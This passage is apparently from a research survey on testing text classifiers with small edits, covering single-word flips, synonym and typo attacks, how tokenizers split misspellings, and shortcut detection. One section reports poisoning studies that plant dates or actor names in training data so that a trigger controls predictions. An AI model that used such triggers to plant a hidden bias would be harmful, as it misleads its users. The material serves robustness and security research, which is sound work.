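Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that many successful attacks had changed only one word. This was true of 49.2% of TextFooler's flips on film reviews and 17.0% on news. They proposed two measures of this weakness. The first, κ (kappa), belongs to a word:

κ(w) = share of correctly classified sentences that w can flip by replacing one word.

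The program tries w in every position, and a single flip is enough for the sentence to count. The second, ρ (rho), belongs to the classifier. It is the share of all sentence-and-word pairs for which no position gives a flip, so

ρ = 1 − the average of κ(w) over the vocabulary.

Computing exact values for BERT took 197 hours on a graphics processor for news and 115 for film reviews. In news, 95% of the roughly 30,000 words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the sentences, and the most powerful 0.1% could flip as many as 38.7%. For film reviews the figures were 12.4% and 49.4%. The classifier's ρ was 90.9% for news and 83.8% for film reviews, so an average word could flip about 9% of news sentences and 16% of review sentences. These sentences came from the training data. Xu and colleagues report a lower ρ of 77.2% on film reviews outside it.

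Neither measure accounts for the meaning of the edited sentence. Replacing "excellent" with "dreadful" counts as a flip, even though the new answer is correct. A high κ therefore shows that a word is powerful, but not that the classifier is wrong to respond to it. Some powerful words look like shortcuts. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology news.

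To find flips that are real errors, Xu and colleagues tried the 50 words with the highest κ in every position and kept only edits that left the sentence similar to the original. These edits flipped BERT's answer on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of film reviews. Human raters thought the original label was still right for 87% of the edited news items and 93% of the edited reviews, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler's edits. If the reviews they rated are typical, almost a third of TextFooler's apparent successes on film reviews may not be mistakes by the model.

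### Checking that the edits keep the meaning

Programs usually check whether an edit preserves meaning by turning words and whole sentences into lists of numbers, as Wang and Culotta did with contexts. They then compare two lists using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. They reject an edit if the similarity falls below a chosen threshold, such as the 0.7 TextFooler used for words.

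These checks can miss bad edits. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found that TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, which seems reasonable.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym-based program, averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors after the edit in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. People correctly told TextFooler's sentences from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

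Jin and colleagues asked judges whether each sentence edited by TextFooler was similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous, and reported that the edits preserved meaning. Morris and colleagues argue that people may call two sentences "similar" just because they share most of their words. I think Morris and colleagues are right to ask about meaning directly, since changing "good" to "bad" can reverse the meaning of a review while leaving every other word the same.

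They then raised the thresholds to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, which they chose using human ratings, and rejected any edit that introduced a grammatical error. They kept TextFooler's search method. The table shows the results against BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original checks | Meaning rating, stricter checks | Success rate, original checks | Success rate, stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
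| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate on one-sentence film reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold instead gave 28.7%, and removing the grammar check gave 11.6%. One flip that passed all the checks came from the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". BERT correctly classified it as negative, but classified it as positive when "film" became "films".

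Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that keep meaning and grammar intact. But the fall in success probably overstates how many of the original flips were invalid, because an edit can change the meaning a little and still keep the correct label, as replacing Spielberg's name does. The stricter checks removed nearly nine in ten of the flips on one-sentence reviews, while Xu and colleagues' raters thought 69% of TextFooler's edits to film reviews kept the correct label. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues had already dropped the least similar edits.

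People find these edits hard to write too. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), human writers tried to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words. When they were asked to keep the sentiment and make the text sound natural, they fooled it 49% of the time, but only 58% of their successful edits kept the original sentiment, compared with 90% of the unsuccessful ones. An edit is more likely to flip the model's answer if it also changes the right answer, so the proportion of invalid edits will be higher among the successful ones than among all attempts.

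### Choosing words by attribution score

An *attribution score* estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. The deletion score is a simple example. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, compared several such scores on film reviews, news and software issue reports, using small classifiers of up to about half a billion parameters. The best score was *occlusion*, which replaces a word with a blank and records the fall in the model's output. It did better than scores based on gradients and on attention, the part of the network that determines how much each word draws on the others.

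A larger language model then removed the chosen word or replaced it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb". Chen and Besenk used an NLI model to check that the original and edited texts entailed each other. Checking only that the original entailed the edited text could miss a deleted detail, since "The acting was superb but the plot was weak" entails "The acting was superb", but not the other way round. They also rejected edits that made the text much less predictable to GPT-2, an older language model, because this is a sign of awkward wording.

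When the program deleted the highest-scoring word from film reviews, 17.57% of the edits flipped the answer of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, but only 1.71% both flipped the answer and passed the checks. Some of the rejected flips were probably real errors, because the NLI check rejected many edits that people considered valid. But people agreed that the label was unchanged in 94.7% of the edits it accepted.

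The way of making the edit mattered more than whether an attribution score chose the word. When the language model made the edits, 4.63% produced a verified flip if occlusion chose the word, and 3.91% if the choice was random. Averaged over occlusion and random choice, the language model's edits produced verified flips 4.27% of the time, and plain deletion 1.48%. The gap between scored and random choice was far wider for DeepWordBug, but that program could make 30 edits per text and didn't check their meaning.

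Some of the verified flips do involve non-causal words. Removing "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the predicted topic. In the software reports, removing the word "bug" often led to a wrong category even when the rest of the report clearly described an error. In those cases the model failed to use the other evidence, but it wasn't relying on an irrelevant word, because "bug" is also evidence of an error.

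## What a changed character does to the model's input

Several of the programs in the last section flip a model's answers by misspelling words. A person reads "excelletn" as "excellent", but most current language models receive tokens rather than individual letters, and one changed letter can replace a familiar token with several unrelated ones.

### How a tokenizer splits a misspelt word

Most models use a method called byte-pair encoding. As Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, explain, the tokenizer first learns a list of merges from a large collection of text:

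1. Split the text into bytes. In plain English text, each character is one byte.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, and merge it into a new token.
3. Repeat, keeping the merges in order.

To split a new text, the tokenizer starts again from single bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. It never merges across a space. A common word usually ends up as one token because the list of merges contains every merge needed to build it.

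A merge applies only when its two pieces are next to each other. If a letter changes or moves, some of the merges that built the word no longer apply, and others may apply instead. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "apepl", a scrambled "apple", which a tokenizer may split into "ap", "e" and "pl". Only one letter has moved, but the model now looks up three lists of numbers, one for each piece. Nothing in the lookup connects them to "apple", so the model has to learn that connection in training.

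At least the letters are still there, whereas the LSTM that DeepWordBug attacked usually saw only an unknown word.

A typo changes both a word's letters and how the word is split into tokens, but a tester can also change only the split. Jain, Day and Can (2026) call this *retokenization* in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*. They give the example of "probable", which a tester can feed to a model as "prob" and "able" instead of as a single token.

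### How much one letter disturbs

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared four kinds of noise: replacing characters with random ones, hitting a neighbouring key, making the errors typical of scanning software (such as "m" for "rn"), and dropping whole words. They measured the disturbance by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original token sequence into the new one. In all five tokenizer families they checked, random character noise disturbed 4 to 10 times as many tokens as word dropout at the same rate.

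Editing characters and words at "the same rate", such as 10% of each, is not an even comparison. If each letter has a 10% chance of changing, about 41% of five-letter words will contain a changed letter. The gap is smaller for single edits. One changed character disturbed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 for one dropped word. For a test that edits one word, the relevant ratio is therefore closer to two or three.

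Tao and colleagues then tested 18 open language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, including models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 series. For each model, they compared the probabilities it gave to the next token before and after the noise. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and rises as they move apart. If JS is this divergence, then 1 − JS is how much of the original prediction the model keeps. To see how much the models differed, they computed

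spread = standard deviation of (1 − JS) across models / mean of (1 − JS) across models,

and averaged it over the noise levels. The spread was 2.0% under word dropout and 4.8% under character noise. Both figures are small, but they suggest that results from a misspelling test on one model are a poorer guide to another model than results from a deletion test.

The tokenizer seems to be part of the reason. The spread under character noise was 14.2% among nine models that turn whole sentences into lists of numbers, but only 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups whose members shared a tokenizer. Tao and colleagues also trained a model that reads one character at a time, so a typo can't change how its text is split. With 10% of characters changed, it kept 70% of its usual score, while three ordinary models trained in the same way kept 49% to 55%.

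Even when a word edit and a character edit disturbed the same number of tokens, the word edit shifted the model's internal representation about three times as far, so the number of disturbed tokens doesn't fully explain the difference. This makes sense if the model can still get some of the meaning of "excellent" from "excelletn", but none when the word is missing.

### Two explanations for a flip

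Suppose a model labels "An excellent film about a newspaper" positive, but switches to negative when "excellent" becomes "excelletn". The model may have failed to link the misspelling to "excellent", its only evidence for a positive label. Or the misspelling's unusual tokens may have caused the switch, and would have done so anywhere in the sentence. Three control edits help distinguish these explanations.

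| Edit | Edited review | What a flip would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell the evidence word | "An excelletn film about a newspaper" | Either explanation |
| Misspell an irrelevant word in the same way | "An excellent film about a newspapre" | Odd tokens alone can flip the answer |
| Delete the evidence word | "A film about a newspaper" | Losing the word can flip the answer |
| Replace it with a correctly spelled neutral word | "An animated film about a newspaper" | Losing the word can flip the answer, even with ordinary tokens and a complete sentence |

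"Excellent" and "newspaper" both have nine letters, and the edit swaps the last two letters of each. They may still split into different numbers of tokens, so the tester should check the splits and pick another control word if they are very different. The last two edits leave a review with no opinion in it, so neither label is correct. The tester should check whether the model gives the same answer as it did after the misspelling.

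If the answer flips in every row except the second, the cause is probably the loss of the word. If it flips only in the first two, the unusual tokens are the more likely cause. If only the first edit flips it, the new pieces may have associations of their own, and the tester should try other misspellings of the same word. A tester with access to the model's tokens can also split "excellent" into different tokens without changing its letters, so that any flip comes from the split alone.

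In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the second control on maths word problems that contained an added irrelevant sentence. They swapped neighbouring letters either in text needed for the answer or in an equally long piece of the irrelevant text. Across four models, accuracy fell by 21.0 percentage points when the swaps were in the needed text and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant text. The smaller drop could be due to chance. In these problems, odd tokens did little harm unless they replaced something the model needed.

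Swapping characters in a number can change the problem, for example by turning 48 into 84. In a separate analysis of the same kind of typo, Zhu and colleagues found that models went from right to wrong in 77% of cases when the typo was in a number and in 33% otherwise. They note that a corrupted number is still a valid number and that nothing in the text reveals the original. Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore be correct answers to a new problem. The 21-point drop may have the same flaw if the damaged text included numbers. A tester can avoid this by leaving numbers alone or by treating any change to them as an edit that changes the correct answer.

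### How well models cope

Models perform best when an edit changes how the text is split into tokens but leaves the letters the same. Zheng and colleagues tested this on three models that had been through *instruction tuning*, extra training on following instructions. When every character was its own token, Qwen2.5 7B kept 90.8% of its usual performance over 20 benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B kept 79.4% and OLMo 2 7B kept 62.0%. When words were split at random into smaller pieces, the figures were 93.4%, 87.7% and 73.1%. Models without instruction tuning did much worse, producing text full of errors like "haviin". Zheng and colleagues think these models treat the unusual tokens as misspellings and imitate them, whereas instruction-tuned models have learned to answer fluently whatever the style of the question.

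Zhuo and colleagues also changed the letters, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They made severe "typos" by deleting one letter, replacing one, swapping two and adding one in each chosen word. They also shuffled the letters within words and inserted invisible characters, which tokenizers still process. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Edit | Qwen3 30B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
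|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| Same letters, each word split at a random point | 93.5 | 93.2 | not tested |
| Same letters, one token per character | 91.4 | 88.3 | not tested |
| Letters shuffled in 30% of words | 71.6 | 79.8 | 91.9 |
| Letters shuffled in all words | 40.7 | 35.8 | 90.4 |
| Four typos in each of 30% of words | 48.2 | 62.5 | 74.8 |
| Four typos in every word | 1.1 | 6.9 | 16.0 |
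| One invisible character after each visible one | 43.4 | 10.0 | 88.5 |

The typos and the shuffling didn't change numbers or very short words, so altered numbers can't explain the losses from those edits. The invisible characters were inserted throughout the text, including between the digits of numbers. DeepSeek-Reasoner's 90.4% on fully shuffled text is remarkable, since a person would struggle to read it. But GSM8K has been public since 2021, and the model may have recognised some problems from their numbers and unchanged words.

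Milder typos also lower accuracy. Zhu and colleagues changed one character in 10% of the words. Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 70.6% when they replaced letters with ones from neighbouring keys, and to 56.9% when they swapped adjacent letters. Adding filler such as "um" and "you know" barely lowered it, to 84.0%.

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the two kinds of typo, but not on filler. Its average score over four tasks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with neighbouring keys and 85.8% with swaps. With its reasoning setting on high, the average fell from 90.5% to 75.8% with neighbouring keys and 81.8% with swaps. They suggest that longer reasoning carries the early mistake through more steps. Each task had only 100 questions, so some of the difference between the two reasoning settings could be chance.

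### Why these results fit together

The three studies changed different things. Zheng and colleagues kept every letter, so the input still contained all the information needed to identify the words. Filler adds a few familiar tokens and leaves the rest of the text almost unchanged. A typo changes a letter as well as the split into tokens, so the model has to infer the word from damaged pieces. Qwen3 30B lost less than 3 points when Zhuo and colleagues changed only the split, but 46 points when they put typos in 30% of the words.

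The number of pieces a word is split into matters less than whether the model can recover the word from them. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on 100 GSM8K problems containing either scanning errors or swapped letters. Scanning errors broke words into more pieces, but accuracy was higher with them (91%) than with swapped letters (79%). Accuracy on clean text was 95%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning errors produce more familiar pieces.

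The way the tokenizer splits text can still hurt accuracy when stray characters are mixed in with the real ones. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" after every character, Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, but the model did better with two As after every character. They found that the tokenizer often merged a single "A" with a neighbouring letter. When they forced every character to be its own token, the advantage of two As over one disappeared.

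An unusual split into tokens may also lower a weaker model's performance more than a typo does. Jain and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B solved more programming problems when the prompts contained typos than when they were retokenized. The two edits may have differed in severity, but Zheng and colleagues also found that retokenization lowered OLMo 2 7B's performance more than that of any other model they tested.

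### Tests on other recent models

The losses are smaller on multiple-choice questions, but even strong models have them. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Their word-level edits included typos, extra spaces, splitting or joining words, and removing common words such as "the". For each benchmark, they recorded the largest loss from any one of these edits. These losses averaged 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, compared with 7.5 for Qwen3 32B and 9.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, by about 2%.

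Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step only slightly reduced the average loss from typos, extra spaces and missing common words, from 2.8 points to 2.4. With GPT-5.4, reasoning made the loss larger.

A model's size does not reliably predict its robustness. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between them. On one reasoning benchmark, typos lowered Phi-4's performance by 9.79%, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B improved slightly. Within the Qwen3 series, Zhuo and colleagues found that larger models generally did better on misspelt maths problems. But among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, Tao and colleagues found that character noise shifted next-token probabilities most in the largest models. This is compatible with the Qwen3 result, since probabilities can shift without changing the final answer.

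The type of typo also matters in Korean. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in jamo, the letters that make up Korean syllable blocks, reduced the performance of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B more than missing spaces did.

Because the losses vary so much with the model, the task and the kind of typo, a tester can't use a typical flip rate from another study. The tester has to run the control misspellings through the same model as the main test.

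### How a network may rebuild the word

A process called *word recovery* may explain how a model can read split words. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this process in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B, using correctly spelled questions split into one token per character.

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each position in the text, called a *hidden state*. Yang and colleagues compared each hidden state with the input lists for all the tokens in the vocabulary, and noted the five closest tokens. If T is the set of tokens that the text would normally contain, and P is the set of all the tokens they noted at a layer, then

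recovery score = (number of tokens in both T and P) / (number of tokens in T).

The best layer's score ranged from 51% to 97%, depending on the model and the benchmark. So when given a word as separate letters, the models often formed an internal representation close to that of the whole word's token.

To find out whether the models used these recovered words, Yang and colleagues removed them. Each token has a direction w in the space of hidden states. With w scaled to length 1, they replaced each hidden state h belonging to that word with

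h − (h · w)w,

which removes the part of h that points along w. Doing this from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially, while starting in later layers had little effect. This suggests that the models build the word early and use it soon afterwards. Recovery also depends on attention between the letters of the same word: when Yang and colleagues blocked it in the early layers, both recovery and accuracy fell.

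The recovery score doesn't explain why some models lose less accuracy than others. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5 7B recovered 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Llama's larger loss may be partly due to late recovery, since it recovered only about a quarter of the tokens in its early layers. Yang and colleagues say that early recovery is associated with robustness within a family of models, but they can't fully explain the differences between families.

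These experiments used correct letters, so they don't show that a network rebuilds "excellent" from "excelletn" in the same way. Zhu and colleagues' experiments with typos suggest that when recovery fails, attending to the right place doesn't help if the word there is still damaged. In four models, they restored the clean text's attention pattern, its token lists, or both. Restoring attention alone made accuracy worse in three of the models and had no clear effect in the fourth. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

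If a model can still work out what a misspelled word was, its answer may not change even though it relies on that word. Misspelling a word is therefore an unreliable way to remove it, and testers should delete or replace the word instead.

### When a search chooses the edit

A control misspelling also has to be designed to be as harmful as the one under test. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) picked random positions in Wikipedia text and used HotFlip's gradient method to choose replacement tokens. They then put random tokens in the same positions, so that only the method of choosing replacements differed.

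Replacing the chosen tokens changed GPT-2's continuation of the text more than replacing random ones. Chan and colleagues measured the difference from the original continuation on a scale where 0 means identical. With up to 5% of the tokens replaced, the difference was 0.25 for chosen tokens and 0.18 for random ones. With up to 30% replaced, it was 0.64 for chosen tokens and 0.57 for random ones. On average, the pattern was the same in all six models they tested, four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models.

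If a program tries many misspellings of "excellent" and keeps the most damaging one, a single random misspelling of "newspaper" is too weak a control. The tester should either run the same search on both words, with the same number of attempts, or choose one rule in advance, such as swapping the last two letters, and apply it to both.

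## Removing a suspected irrelevant word while keeping the meaning

A tester who suspects that a model relies on "Spielberg" can delete the name, replace it or rewrite the sentence without it. But the tester doesn't know beforehand whether the model relies on the name, so they can't easily tell whether the test works. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model to rely on a word they have chosen, as Zhou and colleagues did with "honestly".

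### Words planted in the training data

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted dates, country names and HTML tags in texts with one particular label. They then *fine-tuned* language models on these texts, meaning they took models already trained on general text and trained them further on one task. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small add-on.

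In one experiment, they added a single date to every training text with the chosen label. They then added a date to all 25,000 test texts, whatever the correct label, and counted the predictions.

| Training data | Texts classified as 0 | Texts classified as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted date | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date planted in texts labelled 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date planted in texts labelled 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

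One date was enough to decide nearly every prediction.

Mateos Salles and colleagues also compared accuracy on clean texts with accuracy on texts where the planted words appeared only with their own label. With the smallest add-on, the planted words raised a 22-million-parameter model's accuracy on film reviews by 20.1 percentage points, but Llama 3 8B's by only 0.95. Llama may still have relied on the words, because a model that already classifies nearly every review correctly has little to gain from a clue that points to the right answer. The experiment in the table is a better test because the date also appeared in texts where it pointed to the wrong answer.

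In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews, much like the "Spielberg" example. They put one "good" actor's name only in positive training reviews and one "bad" actor's name only in negative ones, adding the names to about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. They then trained GPT-2 on the reviews, swapped names in new reviews, and measured the model's accuracy.

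| Correct label | Original name | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

Putting the "bad" actor in a positive review lowered accuracy by 30 points, although the review was just as positive. Changing a name did not by itself cause the drop. In a separate run, accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with random names of the same length and gender, and 63.5% with the "bad" actor.

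When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, GPT-2 misclassified every test review that contained the misleading actor's name. Even when the names were in 0.1% of reviews and each actor appeared with the expected label 80% of the time, the misleading name lowered accuracy by 4 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect inside the network. A few attention heads (the units that make up the attention mechanism) in the last layers detected the actor's name and pushed the prediction towards a label. The researchers then inserted the signals that the "bad" name had produced along this route while the model processed a random name. This alone lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11 points, more than half of the full effect.

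Researchers can check a test by planting words in the training data, because they then know what the right result is. They first have to confirm that the model relies on the planted words, since it may not have learned to use them. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) therefore trains two models of the same design, one on the original data and one on data with planted words. Both should do about equally well on ordinary texts, and the second should also score well on texts where only the planted word determines the label. The protocol was meant for methods that rank words by importance, but it also suits small-edit tests, where removing the planted word should change many of the second model's answers and few of the first's.

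A test that passes this check can still miss natural shortcuts, such as a director's name in a film review. The name often appears alongside real praise, unlike a date in the middle of the review, which is unrelated to the rest of the text.

A paraphrase can fail to remove the suspect word. Mateos Salles and colleagues had language models rewrite texts to remove words the researchers had planted. This cut the success rate of their manipulation from 50.1% to 18.8%. The rewriting removed HTML tags but often kept dates and country names, which look like part of the content. In eight setups where more than 75% of the planted words survived, the manipulation worked 62% to 85% of the time. A tester who uses a language model to rewrite texts should therefore have a program check that the word is gone.

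### How UNMASK finds and tests patterns

Ravuru and Srivastava built such a check into UNMASK, which looks for suspicious patterns in natural data and then tests whether a classifier uses them. On MultiNLI, it works like this:

1. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that should not matter. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One rule, for example, returns true if the hypothesis contains a word from a list that includes "never", "no" and "not".
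2. Qwen3 32B checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o corrects the faulty ones. A program removes near-duplicates.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns that go with a label in 70% of the examples, with a correction for the number of patterns tested. Each pattern has to pass again on the other 30%. Both times its *odds ratio* must be at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label are at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern is present.
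4. The program ranks the remaining patterns by strength, frequency and reliability, and keeps the top ten.
5. A screening step uses examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. The classifier has to predict the pattern's label more often on these than on examples without the pattern.
6. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the correct label. The rule from step 1 confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3 32B labels the new text without seeing the expected answer. If a rewrite fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
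7. The classifier reads both versions. For each pair, the program computes

Δp = p(label | rewritten text) − p(label | original text).

Ravuru and Srivastava call a pattern *exploited* if the average Δp is below −0.03, a fall of more than 3 percentage points, and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. The test uses changes in probability rather than how often the predicted label flips. It compares each text with its own rewrite, so differences between texts don't obscure the effect.

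GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 MultiNLI examples, and 172 remained after the corrections and the removal of duplicates. The top ten all passed the screening step for both BERT and RoBERTa. The rewrites confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten, with the average drop in BERT's probability for the label.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Fall in probability (points) | Confirmed for |
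|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
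| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava present it as a strong association that the models don't use, but it is a poor example. Removing it lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two of the confirmed patterns. It failed because only 27 pairs were available. The researchers estimate that a test of this size would detect such an effect only about a third of the time, so whether BERT uses the pattern is still unknown.

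On 78 pairs, removing the pattern with "there" and "no" clearly affected BERT but had almost no effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91).

### Whether the rewrites kept the correct answer

A reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites, 50 from MultiNLI and 50 from a set of toxic and harmless online comments. The correct label was unchanged in 94 of them, 45 from MultiNLI and 49 from the comments. The five MultiNLI failures were borderline: GPT-4o had softened or narrowed the original, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely".

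If one rewrite in ten mistakenly changed the correct label, and the classifier rightly lowered the old label's probability from 1 to 0 in those cases, the average would fall by 10 points, about as much as many of the effects in the table. Label changes are a less likely explanation for the patterns that only BERT uses, because RoBERTa received the same rewrites and its probabilities should have fallen too if the correct labels had changed.

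### The sentiment result

UNMASK confirmed no patterns in sentiment classification. Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on BERT with two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The top ten patterns for each set were mostly lists of opinion words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". They had enough suitable reviews to test five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB. Removing these patterns changed the label's probability by an average of only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

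Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result. They argue that opinion words express the label, whereas word overlap in NLI is logically independent of it, so a test for shortcuts should reject opinion words. They also describe opinion words as correlations that models "have learned to ignore".

The experiment doesn't support that description. GPT-4o had to remove "excellent" without using a near-synonym and keep the review positive, but a review can't stay positive without expressing approval. "An excellent film from Spielberg" might become "A film from Spielberg that I would gladly see again". A model that relied on "excellent" in the original could still classify the new sentence correctly by relying on "gladly". Many reviews also contain other praise that the rewrite leaves in place, especially on IMDB, where reviews average 231 tokens.

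Another of their experiments suggests that BERT does use these words. When they erased the information linked to the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's internal representation, its accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Erasing this information is a much cruder change than removing a few words, but the drop would be surprising if BERT did not use them.

The null result shows that BERT can recognise the same opinion in different words. That is a good property, but it doesn't show how much BERT relies on "excellent" when the word is there. The result is also weak evidence that the test works, because a rewrite that has to preserve the opinion will tend to give a null result for any opinion word. The evidence comes from one training run of one model, and the reviewer's check of 100 rewrites included no film reviews.

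UNMASK can also confirm words that are real evidence. On the online comments, it confirmed all ten patterns for both models, and the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults are good evidence that a comment is toxic, so if the rewritten comments were still toxic, BERT's fault was missing toxicity expressed in other ways, as with the software reports that models misread without the word "bug".

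### Patterns removed together

Suspicious patterns often occur in the same text, and GPT-4o removed them together. For example, one rewrite of a MultiNLI text about temples in Nepal removed four patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava say that the measured change is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes, so the falls in the table can't be added up or credited to single patterns. For the online comments, they also ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns still had an effect on BERT in this test, but interjections had an effect only in combination with other patterns.

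The Nepal example also shows that exact rules can miss words they should catch. GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one" in the hypothesis with "cannot" and "unknown". The edited hypothesis passed the check for removing negation because the rule's list contains "can't" but not "cannot". If "cannot" also affects BERT's prediction, the measured effect of negation is too small.

### What retraining gained on HANS

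If BERT really relies on word overlap, training it not to should improve its answers where overlap is misleading. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this with HANS, a dataset that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built for the purpose. HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. In every pair, all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise, but the hypothesis follows from the premise in only half of them. It targets three faulty rules:

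| Faulty rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made from the premise's words follows | "The doctor was paid by the actor." | "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Any unbroken run of words from the premise follows | "The doctor near the actor danced." | "The actor danced." |
| Any complete clause or phrase from the premise follows | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." | "The artist slept." |

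Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage these rules. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that fit the first rule and only 261 that contradicted it. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, labeled almost every pair in HANS "entailment". Its accuracy was 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT scored 52.4% on HANS, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They retrained it alongside a simple model given only the confirmed patterns. They scored the two models' combined predictions during training, so BERT had less to gain from learning the patterns itself. They also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. BERT's score rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

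Most of BERT's gain came from pairs where the hypothesis didn't follow. On those pairs, its accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5% for the first rule, from 1.4% to 19.3% for the second and from 5.3% to 34.7% for the third. BERT still got most of these pairs wrong for the second and third rules, and the results for the first rule varied widely across three training runs.

The improvement supports the finding that BERT relied on word overlap, but it is weaker evidence that the rewrites were needed. UNMASK's patterns brought BERT to 63.8% with a simpler version of the retraining. Without any rewriting, a list of ten single words chosen by their association with the labels brought it to 60.5% in one run.

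### Replacing names in causal questions

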